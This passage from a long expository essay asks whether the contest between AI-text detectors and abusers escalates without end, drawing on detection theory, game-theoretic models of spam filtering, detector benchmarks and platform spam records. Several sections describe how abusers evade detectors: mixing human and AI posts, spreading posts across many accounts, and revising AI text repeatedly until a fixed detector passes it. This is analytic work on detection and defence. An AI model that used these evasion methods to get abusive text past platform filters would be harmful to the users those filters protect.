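Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the AI predicts human text than a perfect model of human writing would. Training a language model to predict human text reduces KL, which lowers the upper limit on TV. But KL adds up over the words of a text. A model that falls short by only 0.001 units per word has a total KL of 0.5 over 500 words, and the inequality allows a TV of up to 0.5. To guarantee a TV of 0.1 or less at that length, the shortfall per word would have to be 25 times smaller. Chatbots are also trained further to be helpful, and that training does not aim to match human writing.

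Ordinary AI output had not converged with human text by late 2026. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that the best detectors caught 97% of fully AI-written texts while flagging about 0.01% of human ones. By the argument behind the AUROC bound, this is possible only if the two sets of texts had a TV of at least about 0.97. But the texts came from public benchmarks, and an abuser who edits or rewrites AI output may get much closer to human text.

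### Judging accounts instead of single posts

According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), any "text-only, one-shot detector" must trade false positives against misses as long as human and AI text overlap. A platform has more evidence than a single text, because it can usually see everything an account has posted.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, showed that if all the posts come independently from one source, the total variation distance between a human's collection of posts and an AI's grows with the number of posts and approaches 1. Detection is therefore possible with enough posts unless the two distributions are identical. Their example is deciding whether a person or a bot runs a Twitter account.

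If 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts contain a dash, and they are otherwise indistinguishable, the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.1. A detector that sees one post can be right at most 55% of the time, but one that counts dashes over 100 posts is right about 84% of the time, and over 500 posts almost 99%. At a false positive rate of 1%, counting dashes catches about 98% of AI accounts with 500 posts each, while a detector that sees one post catches at most 11% of AI posts.

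In this example, the number of posts needed grows as 1/TV², so a gap one tenth as large requires 100 times as many posts. This is closer to a worst case, although Chakraborty and colleagues present it as the number detection requires in general. If a tenth of AI posts contained a phrase that no human ever wrote, TV would again be 0.1, but 44 posts from each account would be enough to expose 99% of AI accounts with no false positives. In an experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues raised a simple classifier's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97 by giving it two passages from the same source instead of one.

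#### Where the independence assumption fails

Posts from one account are rarely independent. A bot may post on one topic for a week or reuse a template, so each new post adds little information. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent posts and found that the number of posts needed for detection rises with the size of each related group and the strength of the dependence. By a standard formula from survey statistics, 500 posts in 10 groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, carry about as much information as 20 independent posts. The dash-counting detector would then be right about 67% of the time instead of 99%.

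A person's posts are also not a random sample of all human writing. An honest user who uses dashes in 55% of posts looks the same to the detector as the AI in the example. With 500 posts, the detector would wrongly flag this user about 98% of the time, and more posts would make the error more likely. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language produce very different prose. A detector for general use has to separate AI text from every kind of honest writer, and some individuals can write much like AI even when the average human distribution is far from AI text.

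Abusers can also reduce the evidence from each account. If AI writes only a fifth of an account's posts and a person writes the rest, the gap per post falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and the dash-counting detector needs 25 times as many posts. Alternatively, an abuser can open 500 accounts and post once from each. The platform then has to link the accounts, perhaps by their addresses or the timing of their posts, before it can combine the evidence.

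A platform can also ask for evidence that an account would not otherwise provide. Schnell compares text detectors with the interrogator in Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, who questions an unseen respondent and bases each question on earlier answers. A detector has to work with a finished text, but an interrogator can increase the total variation distance between human and machine answers by choosing questions that the two answer differently. A verification request to a suspicious account works similarly, but only while the abuser can't automate the answer.

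### An endpoint at chance level

If AI text did converge completely on human text, TV would be 0 and even a million posts would give no evidence of their origin. A detector would flag the same share of AI and human posts, so one with a false positive rate of 1% would miss 99% of AI posts. The abuser would gain nothing by making the text more human, nor the platform by refining the detector, so both methods and the success rate would stay stable. Spending on origin detection should also fall to zero, because the detector would only inconvenience honest users.

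Complete convergence would end the contest over origin, and the platform would lose. It therefore does not support the fourth premise, that nothing bounds the process.

Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, illustrate this endpoint formally. Two neural networks train against each other. The generator produces fakes, such as images of faces, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an item x is real. If real items follow the distribution p and fakes follow q, the discriminator's best estimate is

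D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x))

The generator does best when q equals p, and D(x) is then 1/2 for every item. Neither network can improve on this by changing alone, so it is an equilibrium. The proof assumes networks that can represent any distribution. In practice, training often oscillates or leaves the generator producing only a few kinds of fake, so the two sides may not reach the equilibrium even though it exists.

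The generator only has to pass, but a scammer also has to get paid. If a scammer's messages had exactly the same distribution as honest messages, the scammer would ask for money no more often than honest senders do. The scammer therefore has to leave some difference that a filter for harmful content could detect, and has to decide how much disguise is worthwhile.

### Spam filtering as a game with costs

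*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) added costs to the analysis of this contest. It describes spammers and filter designers as being in a "never-ending game", but its model gives spammers a reason to stop, because they alter an email only if getting it through is worth more than the alteration costs.

Dalvi and colleagues studied naive Bayes, a common type of spam filter that weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate email, then adds up the weights. Spammers can defeat it by adding innocent words. One experiment used 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. The spammer lost 1 point for each added word and gained 20 for each email that got through. The filter missed 94 of the spam emails before they were altered and all 481 afterward.

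The researchers then built a filter that anticipated the alterations. For each innocent-looking email, it calculated which spam emails a spammer trying to limit the changes would have turned into that email, and counted their probabilities as evidence of spam. This filter missed only 93 spam emails and flagged no legitimate ones, whereas the original had wrongly flagged two. The errors on legitimate email fell because a spammer who can add words seldom sends undisguised spam, so an email that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

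In that experiment, each side moved once and the filter's designers knew the spammer's costs exactly. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns repeatedly, they never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Spammers added innocent words to their messages until those words became common in spam and the filter stopped treating them as innocent. Spammers then dropped the words, which soon looked innocent again.

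These are fluctuating dynamics, in which the methods and the success rate both cycle but neither escalates. Each new filter was trained only on the latest round, which probably helped sustain the cycle. In *Digital Red Queen*, training against a longer list of past opponents made cycles less common. Keeping earlier spam in a filter's training data might have a similar effect.

### A threshold that is too expensive to pass

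Moritz Hardt and colleagues formulated this kind of problem in general terms in 2016 and called it strategic classification. As *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it, one player, the Jury, publishes a classifier, and the other, the Contestant, responds in whatever way benefits it most. The Jury anticipates this response when choosing the classifier.

A simple example shows how such a contest can end. A platform gives each post a trust score from 0 to 100 and blocks posts that score below a threshold. Undisguised abusive posts score at most 40. Raising a post's score by Δ points costs the abuser c·Δ, and a post that passes is worth v, so no abuser will raise a score by more than v/c points. If each point costs $0.10 and passing is worth $2, the limit is 20 points, and a threshold above 60 blocks all abusive posts.

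With the threshold just above 40, the abuser with the most convincing posts can pass at almost no cost. If the platform raises the threshold to 45, then 50, then 55, that abuser adapts each time. An observer would see an arms race with no sign of an end. But once the threshold is just above 60, even this abuser would have to spend more than $2 to gain $2, so the race stops. A platform that knew v and c could have set the threshold there at the start.

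The higher threshold harms honest users whose posts score between 40 and 60. If 3% of a million legitimate posts fall in that range, it blocks 30,000 posts. Some honest users may also waste time or money raising their scores. The platform might therefore choose a threshold of 50, which blocks fewer honest posts but lets some abuse through. It would still stop any abuser whose undisguised posts score below 30.

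Whether a threshold can work depends on the ratio v/c. If AI reduced the cost of disguise from $0.10 to $0.01 a point, an abuser could afford to raise a score by 200 points, and no threshold on a 100-point scale would stop them. The contest over this score would still end, because the platform would have no reason to keep using it. A platform does better to score things that are expensive to fake, because a high c narrows the range in which honest users suffer.

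### What foresight changes

Once abusers have given up, nearly all posts that score between 40 and 60 are honest. A platform that looked only at current posts would lower the threshold to stop blocking them, and the abusers would return. The reed warblers at Wicken Fen similarly rejected fewer eggs as cuckoos became scarce. Natural selection does not preserve a defence that currently reduces fitness just because it will be useful later. A platform can keep the higher threshold because its staff can predict that abusers would return if they lowered it. Given that response, neither side gains by changing course, so methods, spending and success rate stay stable with the threshold just above 60.

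Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer modelled adversarial prediction this way in 2011, with the defender moving first and the attacker knowing the defender's model. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012), Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer consider it usually too pessimistic to assume that the attacker knows the model, because email providers do not fully disclose their security measures.

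Secrecy can partly replace a strict rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies people who know only that a threshold lies within some range. Because they prepare for the worst case, they respond as if they faced the strictest threshold in that range. In the example, the platform could announce only that its threshold is between 40 and 61, and then use 45. Cautious abusers would give up, and fewer honest posts would be blocked than at 61. But secrecy works poorly against someone who can send a thousand test posts and see which ones appear.

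Foresight also depends on knowing the abusers' options and costs. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew all of the other's parameters, and acknowledged that this was unlikely in practice. If passing were really worth $3 in the threshold example, abusers could afford to raise their scores by 30 points, and the threshold just above 60 would fail. The platform would find out when abusive posts started getting through, and would have to adjust its estimate of what passing is worth.

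Even with full information, the best rule may be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal rule, meaning one that no small change would improve. This is a worst-case result, and more structured versions of the problem can be much easier. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) deals with a version in which both sides measure their losses as squared errors. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) finds that the best rules in its model belong to a small, simple family even though people respond to them. A platform facing such a problem would not need to keep making its rules more complicated as the responses to them became more complicated.

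### When equilibria fail or require randomness

When neither side can commit, the relevant equilibrium is instead a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing alone. The threshold example has none if both sides choose a fixed action and the platform prefers blocking abuse to sparing the honest posts in the range. If abusers don't disguise their posts, the platform prefers a threshold just above 40. Abusers then raise their scores to match it, and the platform prefers a slightly higher threshold. Once the threshold is just above 60, abusers stop disguising their posts, and the platform again prefers a threshold just above 40.

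In games with a finite number of options, a Nash equilibrium always exists if the players may choose at random. For example, suppose a platform can run only one of two checks on each post. One catches investment scams, which earn the abuser 3 units if they get through, and the other catches parcel-delivery scams, which earn 1. If the platform always ran the same check, abusers would send only the kind of scam that it misses.

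The solution is to run the investment check on a random 75% of posts. An investment scam then earns 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 on average, and a parcel scam earns 1 × 0.75 = 0.75, so the abuser gains nothing by favouring either. If the platform's losses equal the abuser's gains, the abuser's best mixture is 25% investment scams and 75% parcel scams. Both sides keep switching methods unpredictably, but the proportions and the 62.5% success rate stay the same.

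Randomising checks helps a platform only if the abuser can't see which check a post will face. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) applies leader–follower games to targeted phishing emails. It lets both players randomise but notes that the follower typically sees the action the leader actually took. An abuser who could see the platform's choice would send whichever scam it was not checking for.

Brückner and colleagues looked for conditions under which a game between a spam filter's designer and email senders has a Nash equilibrium in which neither side randomises. The designer chooses a weight for each feature of an email, the senders choose how to alter their messages, and the model penalises both for more extreme choices. Their interests conflict but need not be exactly opposed, since a fraudster's profit may differ from the email provider's loss. At least one equilibrium exists if each side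 can choose from a continuous, bounded range of options and its losses curve smoothly upwards. Yes-or-no features, such as whether a message contains a link, can break the first condition.

The game may also have several equilibria. If the provider plays its part in one and the senders play theirs in another, the result can be arbitrarily bad for either side. Brückner and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique if the two sides' losses have matching curvature and their penalties for extreme choices are large enough in combination. So if senders can change their messages easily, the filter must avoid relying heavily on particular features. Christian Kanzow found an error in an earlier proof of uniqueness, in Brückner and Scheffer's *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009).

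Similar conditions apply when the platform commits first. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) proves that a leader–follower equilibrium exists if both sides' options are bounded and the scores and payoffs change without jumps. This holds even if followers misjudge probabilities in the ways psychologists have observed in people.

All of these results assume a fixed set of possible moves. Dalvi and colleagues expected that filters would always need regular human intervention, because resourceful adversaries may do things that no model includes. A new language model can also make existing moves, such as disguise, easier. The old equilibrium then no longer holds, and both sides adjust until they reach another one, if one exists. A series of such releases could look like an endless arms race even if the contest would have settled after each one.

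## Controlled tests of AI-text detectors

Detectors use only some of the differences between human and AI text that they could use in theory, so researchers test detectors on texts of known origin and count the misses and false positives. Most of the human texts in these tests date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, because it is hard to verify that a person wrote a more recent text.

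### How the detectors work

Some detectors compute a statistical score and need no labelled examples. The score is usually based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each successive word of a text. AI text tends to have low perplexity because language models favour likely words. But an unusual subject raises perplexity in both human and AI text. Thorat and Caines mention a GPT-4 text about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Those two words rarely appear together, so the text had high perplexity, and two detectors failed to identify it as AI-written.

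A detector called Binoculars corrects for this with a second language model. It computes

score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

where cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. An odd subject raises both numbers. Suppose a plain AI text has values of 2.4 and 3.0, and the capybara text has 3.6 and 4.5. Both score 0.8. A human text on the plain subject might have 3.3 and 3.0, which gives 1.1, and Binoculars treats the higher score as a sign of a human writer.

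Other detectors are trained classifiers. A developer trains a neural network to distinguish between texts labeled as human or AI. Developers usually get the AI texts by having a language model rewrite the human ones, as *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes. The developer doesn't have to specify which differences matter, but the network may learn some that exist only in its training data.

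Pangram, a commercial detector, is a trained classifier. Its makers repeatedly find texts that it misclassifies, add similar texts to the training data, and retrain it. According to the research group Epoch AI, Pangram's makers report that this pushes the false positive rate towards zero.

By late 2026, general-purpose language models could detect AI-written text without special training. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models the same short instructions and asked who had written each text. Accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best general-purpose models now match Pangram.

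### From RAID to DACTYL

The standard benchmarks of 2023 and 2024 were MAGE, with texts from 27 language models, and RAID, with more than six million texts and 11 kinds of deliberate alteration. Detectors soon did very well on RAID. In a 2025 competition that used it, a small classifier caught 97.7% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 5% of human-written texts.

Thorat and Caines suspected that such results were partly due to easy test material. RAID had prompted language models without giving them human examples to imitate. For DACTYL, released in August 2025, Thorat and Caines gave 11 models such examples. The main dataset has about 640,000 texts, including 145,000 written by AI, in six categories: tweets, product reviews, scientific abstracts, news, student essays and creative writing.

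They ran nine existing detectors on the test portion. Their main measure covers only the part of the ROC curve that a user might accept, where a detector catches at least half of the AI texts and wrongly flags no more than 5% of the human ones. Scores range from 0 for a detector that never reaches that region to 100 for a perfect one. Pangram averaged 76 across the six categories, two open classifiers scored 66 and 61, and Binoculars scored 51. The classifier trained on MAGE scored less than 4. Its AUROC of 0.79 looks much better because AUROC also counts performance at false positive rates that nobody would tolerate.

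Thorat and Caines also trained their own classifiers on DACTYL, and all of them had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on its test texts. To imitate deployment, they then tested two of them on student essays from other collections. At its default threshold, the first wrongly flagged 0.09% of DACTYL's human essays but 91% of the new human essays, and no other threshold they tried did better. The second, at a strict threshold, wrongly flagged 0.35% of DACTYL's human essays and 0.66% of the new ones, and still caught 84% of the new AI essays.

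The second classifier was larger, and Thorat and Caines trained it directly on the measure described above instead of on average error. A classifier of the same size with conventional training did clearly worse on the new essays, so size alone does not explain the advantage. But even the better classifier, which was trained on difficult examples, failed almost completely on the easier AI texts in two older collections, including MAGE, that were generated from simpler prompts.

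### Commercial detectors and false accusations

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source detector. The study paired 1,992 human passages, from restaurant reviews to novels, with AI versions from each of four models. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of AI ones. The other two commercial detectors wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%. The open-source detector, which was trained on GPT-2 output, wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on genre.

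These figures overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre using the same passages on which they tested the detectors. When they applied a threshold of 0.5 to every genre, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, compared with less than 5% in every genre under the tailored thresholds.

Jabarian and Imas recommend that users first set a cap on the false positive rate and then compare how much AI text each detector misses. Under a cap of 0.01%, Pangram missed about 1% of passages from most models. GPTZero and Originality.ai did poorly under that cap and much better at 1%. But 1,992 human passages are too few to verify a rate of 0.01%, since a single mistake would be a rate of 0.05%. A detector that makes no mistakes on 1,992 passages could plausibly have a true rate of 0.15%, which would mean almost 1,500 wrong flags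 on a platform with 990,000 legitimate posts.

In Desai and colleagues' larger sample, Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human texts. This suggests that it wrongly flags no more than about 0.03% of human texts, or 300 on the same platform. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram.

Epoch AI independently tested the versions of the three commercial detectors available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages by 99 well-known writers, 297 AI passages written from only a short request, and 297 AI passages that each imitated a particular author.

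| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% | 29% |

Plain AI text was thus almost always detectable in mid-2026. The imitations were harder to detect, even though the models had no access to the detectors and were not trying to evade them. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as successes would have lowered Pangram's miss rate on the imitations from 10% to 6%.

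False positives also depend on who is writing. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 errors in Epoch AI's test were on published fiction. Yet Originality.ai and Pangram both reliably recognised professional writers' work in an audit by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. Some other detectors in the audit got every text wrong, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. The audit did not measure how much AI text the detectors missed, so a detector that labelled every text human would have passed.

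Early detectors tended to wrongly flag text by people writing in a second language. In DACTYL, the larger difficulty was AI text that imitated English learners. Existing detectors scored below 50 on average when the AI essays imitated learners and at least 58 when they did not, regardless of which group of students wrote the human essays used for comparison. Training on the imitations nearly closed the gap.

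A detector's false positive rate also depends on which verdicts count as positive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled them "AI". But when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. Counting "mixed" labels also raised Pangram's rate considerably. A platform that wanted to catch partly AI-written posts would face this higher rate.

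### When the texts change

Tests of whether detectors keep working often combine the effects of newer models, ordinary human editing, and deliberate adaptation to a detector. Only deliberate adaptation is an opponent's response to the detector. A detector could get worse every year because of new models even if no abuser ever adapted to it.

#### Newer models

Older statistical detectors have done much worse on text from newer models. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) tested two such detectors at a false positive rate of 1%. They caught 77% and 81% of news texts by Llama 2, a model from 2023, but only 4% and 2% of those by GPT-5. The two models differ in more than age, but nobody had designed GPT-5 to evade these detectors.

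Trained classifiers can fail in the same way and then recover. Ren and colleagues tested Pangram on scientific abstracts written by GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026. Pangram flagged only 34% of them as wholly or partly AI-written, although it was nearly perfect on abstracts from older models. An update in May greatly improved its performance. In Pangram's own test from the time of GPT-5.4's release, the detector caught 99.5% of the model's texts. Ren and colleagues could not explain the disagreement, though the length and type of text may have played a part.

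Thorat and Caines argue that a detector only needs to work for a useful period before its makers retrain it. By Ren and colleagues' measurements, Pangram took about two months to catch up with GPT-5.4. That delay might be tolerable for a study of how much AI text journals publish, but a scam campaign could be over by then.

Newer models are not always harder to detect. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the newest and largest models in DACTYL, but also one of the easiest for existing detectors to identify. The makers of Originality.ai suspect that DeepSeek trained it on output from other companies' models, which detectors already recognised. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a paper by a competitor in a detection contest, reports that clues tied to particular AI models never appeared in texts from outside the training domain, whereas measures of vocabulary and of how far a text can be compressed remained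 usable.

#### Ordinary editing

Light editing by people leaves most traces of AI in a text. *Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) uses data from a study in which 81 people revised AI drafts to sound like themselves. Simple classifiers, trained separately for the original and revised drafts, had AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.971 respectively. Because of the separate training, the second result does not show that a detector trained on unedited text would catch the revised drafts.

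*C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese texts, found that detection at a 1% false positive rate generally weakened as human involvement in the writing increased. In a 2025 contest, detectors sorted texts into six categories, including machine-written text that a person had edited. Bevendorff et al. report in *Overview of the 'Voight-Kampff' Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (2025) that the best of 21 entries scored 0.65 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken labels.

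The reverse case, in which AI rewrites or polishes a person's text, is also hard, partly because people disagree about what to call the result. The strongest models that Desai and colleagues tested labelled the wording of such texts as AI-written about 80% of the time, but some of the texts had only a few words changed. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that even Pangram had a high false positive rate under some definitions of AI text. A platform therefore has to decide how much AI assistance makes a text count as AI-written before it can measure its detection errors.

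#### Changes in human writing

Detectors can also become less accurate because the way people write changes. This is hard to measure for recent years because verified human text is scarce, so Ren and colleagues simulated the problem with older text. They trained a classifier on scientific abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later abstracts known to be human-written. It wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating the share of AI text in a collection gave 15% for 2020, when the true share was close to zero.

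In this case the detector gets worse even though no one is trying to evade it, and this harms honest writers. Retraining it requires new human text, which is harder to collect than new AI text. Ren and colleagues know of no solution except paying people to write under conditions that rule out AI, and paid writing may differ from ordinary writing.

### Several rounds of adaptation

Adapting AI text to evade a detector lowers the share that the detector catches, but the size of the drop varies widely between detectors. Most experiments stop after measuring this drop. Maier and colleagues, for example, gave an AI system 20 attempts to revise texts against a detector that could not change. Such a test supports the first two premises of the argument for endless escalation, that abusers adapt and that this worsens the platform's position, but it cannot show what happens after the platform responds.

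Ren and colleagues ran one of the few experiments in which both sides kept adapting. In each of three rounds, an evader produced AI text intended to pass the latest detector. Between rounds, the researchers retrained one detector, an ordinary classifier, on all the AI text produced so far. In the last round, it caught only 49% of the new AI text.

That figure describes the classifier at its weakest, after the evader has adapted and before the next retraining. Ren and colleagues also found that classifiers could separate human and AI text almost perfectly once trained on the right kind of AI text, including text meant to evade detection. Detection therefore fell each time the evader adapted and could recover after each retraining. The spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues tested in 2004 alternated between two levels for a similar reason.

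The second detector in the experiment adapted to incoming texts before classifying them. Given a set of texts known to be human and a batch of unknown origin, it searched for a rule that accepted all the known human texts while flagging as much of the batch as possible. Such a rule tends to accept the human texts in the batch too, because they resemble the known ones. AI texts from the same source resemble one another, so the detector can recognise them as a group even when they are disguised in an unfamiliar way. This detector still caught 99% of AI text in the last round.

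The order of moves explains much of the difference. An ordinary detector is fixed first, so the evader can keep revising a text until it passes. The adaptive detector moves last, adjusting to the texts after they arrive. Its advantage depends on the incoming AI texts having something in common, which is likely when one spammer sends thousands of messages and less likely when many people each use a different tool.

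The detector's false positives were a serious weakness. Ren and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 94.4%, which is the average of the share of AI text caught and the share of human text passed. If the detector caught 99% of AI text, it wrongly flagged about one human sentence in ten. If 1% of posts were AI-written, that error rate would produce about ten wrong flags for every correct one. A stricter threshold or longer texts might reduce the problem.

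The evader also needed more attempts to beat the ordinary classifier in later rounds. If that trend continued, evasion might eventually take too much effort to be worthwhile, but three rounds are too few to tell whether the number of attempts would keep rising or level off.

Several other studies pit an attacker against a detector, but the defender controls both. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) and *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) train a detector together with an artificial attacker so that the detector meets harder examples as it improves. In *CAMF* (2025), one AI agent produces challenging texts while another refines the detection, for one to five rounds. Performance peaked after two or three rounds, then levelled off or dipped slightly. These methods may make a detector more robust, but real abusers keep adapting after the defender's training ends.

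PAN, a series of workshops on text forensics, has run a yearly contest in AI detection since 2024, which could provide a longer record. In 2025, some teams built detectors and others supplied disguised texts to defeat them. Teams submit their detectors as runnable software (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of PAN 2026*). If the organisers kept each year's detectors and texts, they could test detectors on texts from earlier and later years, as in the time-shift experiments on bacteria and phages. This would help show whether detectors gain lasting abilities or lose old ones as they gain new ones.

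### From essays to posts

Most of the best results come from texts much longer than a typical social media post. The average text in Desai and colleagues' collection has 751 words, and Epoch AI's passages have about 500. A short post gives a detector less evidence because it contains fewer word choices. In DACTYL, Pangram was the only existing detector that scored above zero on tweets. Binoculars, which beat every other detector on student essays, scored zero on both tweets and reviews.

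Jabarian and Imas tested passages of fewer than 50 words separately. Originality.ai returned no score for some of them. On short Amazon reviews, Pangram missed at most 1.5% of AI texts from any model, while GPTZero missed up to 13%. On short news passages, both missed far more of the texts from some models, up to 22% for Pangram and 44% for GPTZero, but those percentages seem to come from only nine passages per model.

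Ren and colleagues' classifiers could identify even single AI sentences almost perfectly when trained on similar sentences. But those sentences all came from scientific abstracts, which are far more uniform than platform posts, where one thread may mix slang, quotations and several languages. Desai and colleagues' near-zero false positive rate applies only to English, because they excluded non-English texts after suspecting that some involved machine translation.

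Even a detector that worked on every post would only identify whether AI wrote it, not whether it was harmful. The human tweets in DACTYL, for example, came from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose employees posted divisive messages and false alarms around the 2016 American election. Thorat and Caines correctly labelled these tweets "human" because people wrote them, so a detector could get a perfect score on them only by flagging none of them, even though they were part of a well-known propaganda campaign.

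The news texts in DACTYL allow a more direct comparison because Thorat and Caines had language models imitate both real and fake news articles. Existing detectors averaged 66 on each kind, so they were not consistently better at recognising one as AI-written than the other.

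## Platform records: email spam, bot accounts and AI-written abuse

Unlike researchers testing a detector, platforms don't know beforehand which texts AI wrote. They can count the abuse they find but have to estimate the abuse they miss, and they choose which of these figures to publish. However, email providers and social media companies have been fighting automated abuse for many years, so their records cover far more rounds of evasion and detection than any controlled test.

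### Removals and prevalence

Platforms often publish how many posts or accounts they removed. That number rises when abusers post more, when detection improves, or when both happen. In this invented example, a platform removes 10,000 abusive posts in one month and 20,000 in the next:

| | Abusive posts made | Removed | Left on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 25,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
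| Second month, if abuse doubled | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Second month, if detection improved | 25,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |

The platform would report the same number of removals in both versions of the second month, even though six times as many abusive posts remain in one version as in the other.

Prevalence, the share of views that are of abusive content, is a better measure. To estimate it, a platform draws a random sample of views and asks reviewers to judge the content shown. The sample includes abuse that the filters missed, but reviewers, like filters, can overlook well-disguised propaganda. Abuse is also rare, so the samples have to be large. If one view in 2,000 is abusive, a sample of 10,000 will contain about five abusive views, but could easily contain two or nine by chance. Showing that prevalence had fallen by 20% would take two samples of roughly 360,000 views each.

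Prevalence can fall without any change in the abusers' success rate. If honest posting doubles while the amount of abuse and the filter stay the same, prevalence falls by almost half, although the same share of abusive posts gets through.

In the first quarter of 2019, Facebook removed about 2.2 billion fake accounts and estimated that 5% of its monthly active accounts were fake. In the first quarter of 2025, it removed about 1 billion and estimated 3%. The fall in removals doesn't by itself show that Facebook's defences weakened. Facebook attributed the high number in 2019 to automated attempts to create many accounts at once, and it blocked most of these accounts before they became active. The percentages are shares of accounts rather than views, so they don't show how often users encountered a fake one.

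Reddit's 2026 figures are harder to interpret. The company reported preventing 23 million spam views a day, which Social Media Today described as "a significant increase in inauthentic activity". But the number would also rise if the amount of spam stayed the same and Reddit caught more of it. Reddit must also estimate how many people would have seen each post, because a prevented view never took place.

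Reddit also reported a 20% fall in users' exposure to spam, which is closer to a measure of prevalence. Chen (2026), in *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, says the fall was from the previous three months, whereas Social Media Today says it was from the previous year. The difference matters because a 20% fall every three months would compound to a 59% fall over a year.

### Email spam

Email has the longest record. In the 1990s, filters blocked known senders and suspicious words, so spammers changed their addresses and misspelled the words. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularised filters that learn from a user's own mail which words suggest spam. Spammers responded by adding innocent words, the tactic that Dalvi and colleagues modelled. Around 2006 many spammers began putting their text inside pictures, where word filters couldn't read it. Filters learned to recognise the pictures,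 and image spam declined quickly after early 2007.

Email providers also came to rely less on the content of messages. Authentication standards let a provider check whether a message comes from the domain in the sender's address. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring authentication from bulk senders, and Google later reported that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages. Spammers can't pass this check by rewording a message, but they can register and authenticate their own domains.

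One of the largest falls in spam came from disconnecting a hosting company, not from filters. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian company whose servers controlled several large botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost immediately, but it recovered within months as spammers found other hosts.

Spam's share of email traffic rose for years and then fell. The security company Symantec estimated that spam made up 89% of email in 2010, and in June 2015 it reported a share below half for the first time in more than a decade. Kaspersky, another security company, put the share at 67% in 2014 and 47% in 2024. Each company measures only the mail its own systems see, so their figures can't form a single series. Both sell spam protection, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the threat, so the decline they report is probably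 real.

Only a very small share of spam now reaches inboxes, at least at the largest providers. Google said in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox, and that Gmail sent less than 0.05% of wanted mail to the spam folder. It has since said that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam. If half of incoming mail is spam, a filter that blocks 99.9% of it lets through one spam message for every 1,000 legitimate ones. If spam made up 89% of mail, as Symantec reported for 2010, the same filter would let through eight. The Gmail figures are Google's own, and a provider can count only the spam that its users or reviewers recognise.

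Spammers and email providers kept changing their methods for three decades, while bulk spammers' success rate at a provider such as Gmail fell to a low level. Neither side publishes what it spends, so it is unclear whether keeping the rate low has become more expensive.

Email fraud can do serious harm even when bulk spam rarely succeeds, because some criminals send a few carefully chosen messages instead of millions. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. Victims in the United States reported losses of $246 million to the FBI in 2015 and $2.8 billion in 2024. Some of this increase may come from victims reporting the crime more often, but harm still needs to be measured separately from the success rate. Like the parasites in the Belgian pond, email fraudsters may be doing more damage with each success.

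### Three waves of social bots

The contest over automated social media accounts is more recent, and its methods changed differently. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, a review by the computer scientist Stefano Cresci, covers research from January 2010, when the first work on detecting these accounts appeared. It distinguishes three waves of bots.

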